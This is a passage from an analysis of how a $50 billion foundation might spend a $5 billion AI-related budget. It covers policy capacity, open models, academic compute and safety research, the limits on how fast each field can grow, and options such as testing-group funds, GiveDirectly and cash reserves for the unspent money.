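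The grants to policy capacity and open models are less certain than they appear in the table, because each is capped at twice an assumed figure for what others spend. If others spent $0.4 billion on policy instead of $0.2 billion, the foundation's grant would rise to between $0.7 billion and $0.8 billion. A larger field can absorb more money, but it is odd to give more because others already do. The foundation should spend a few weeks counting what others give before making these grants.

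Prices from real projects are a better check than the tripling rule. At Horizon's cost per fellow, $0.4 billion would pay for about 2,600 policy fellows, roughly 30 times as many as Horizon had placed by early 2026. The same money could instead endow two policy centres, each with a budget of $10 million a year. The $0.2 billion for open models would pay for about six sets of matched research models, each needing 40 staff.

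The rule gives far too much to academic compute. Even the smallest grant, $0.27 billion, would rent about 15,000 GPUs for a year, nearly three times as many as Isambard-AI has and over five times what 500 academic safety researchers would need. With equal weights, the grant would be $1 billion, enough to rent more than ten times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has. Access is the easiest of the five to expand, since the foundation can give away as cash any money the trials and farm forecasts do not need.

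A different limit changes the unspent money considerably.

| Most a field may grow in one year | Unspent: catastrophe | Unspent: who benefits | Unspent: equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | $2.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Triple | $1.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Five times | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

Even if fields could grow fivefold in a year, the foundation would have money left over under all three sets of weights, because the small fields could not use their full share of $5 billion.

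### What to do with the unspent money

The foundation could push the leftover money into whichever uses still have room. For the reader most concerned with who benefits, this would send $2.8 billion to safety research, which is more than half the budget even though that reader gives it a weight of only 15%. The last of those dollars would do only about a quarter of the good that the last dollar would have done without any limits. Waiting a year loses much less, about 13% of a dollar's expected value even for a funder who sees a 50% chance that the opportunity will close within five years.

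The wait should be short, because a field that triples this year can use much more money the next. For the reader worried about catastrophe, policy capacity could receive up to $1.8 billion in total in the second year, more than the $1.54 billion the formula gives it. If the first year's grants go badly and the field does not grow, the foundation should lower the limit on policy capacity and reconsider its weight.

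Some of the money can do good before then. The reader worried about catastrophe could put $0.85 billion of the $1.41 billion into ten-year funds for three independent testing groups, which would not have to absorb the whole sum at once. The foundation could reserve the remaining $0.56 billion for the later years of grants it has already approved.

The reader most concerned with who benefits has much better uses for the remaining $3.22 billion. GiveDirectly could use about $1 billion of it, and GiveWell's charities could take more. The limit on AI access doesn't apply to these grants because the recipients already have systems for delivering cash, bed nets and vaccines. The reader with equal weights could pay for both the testing funds and GiveDirectly and still have about $0.95 billion left.

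The foundation should keep any remaining money in cash or short-term government bonds, not shares, because it will need the money within a year or two.

It should also publish a date by which it will spend the reserve. *$1 billion is not enough* predicts that the OpenAI Foundation's shares will gain more than it gives away, so its endowment will keep growing. Similarly, if the $50 billion foundation spent only the $1.78 billion in the second column and earned 5% on the rest, it would end the year with $50.6 billion.
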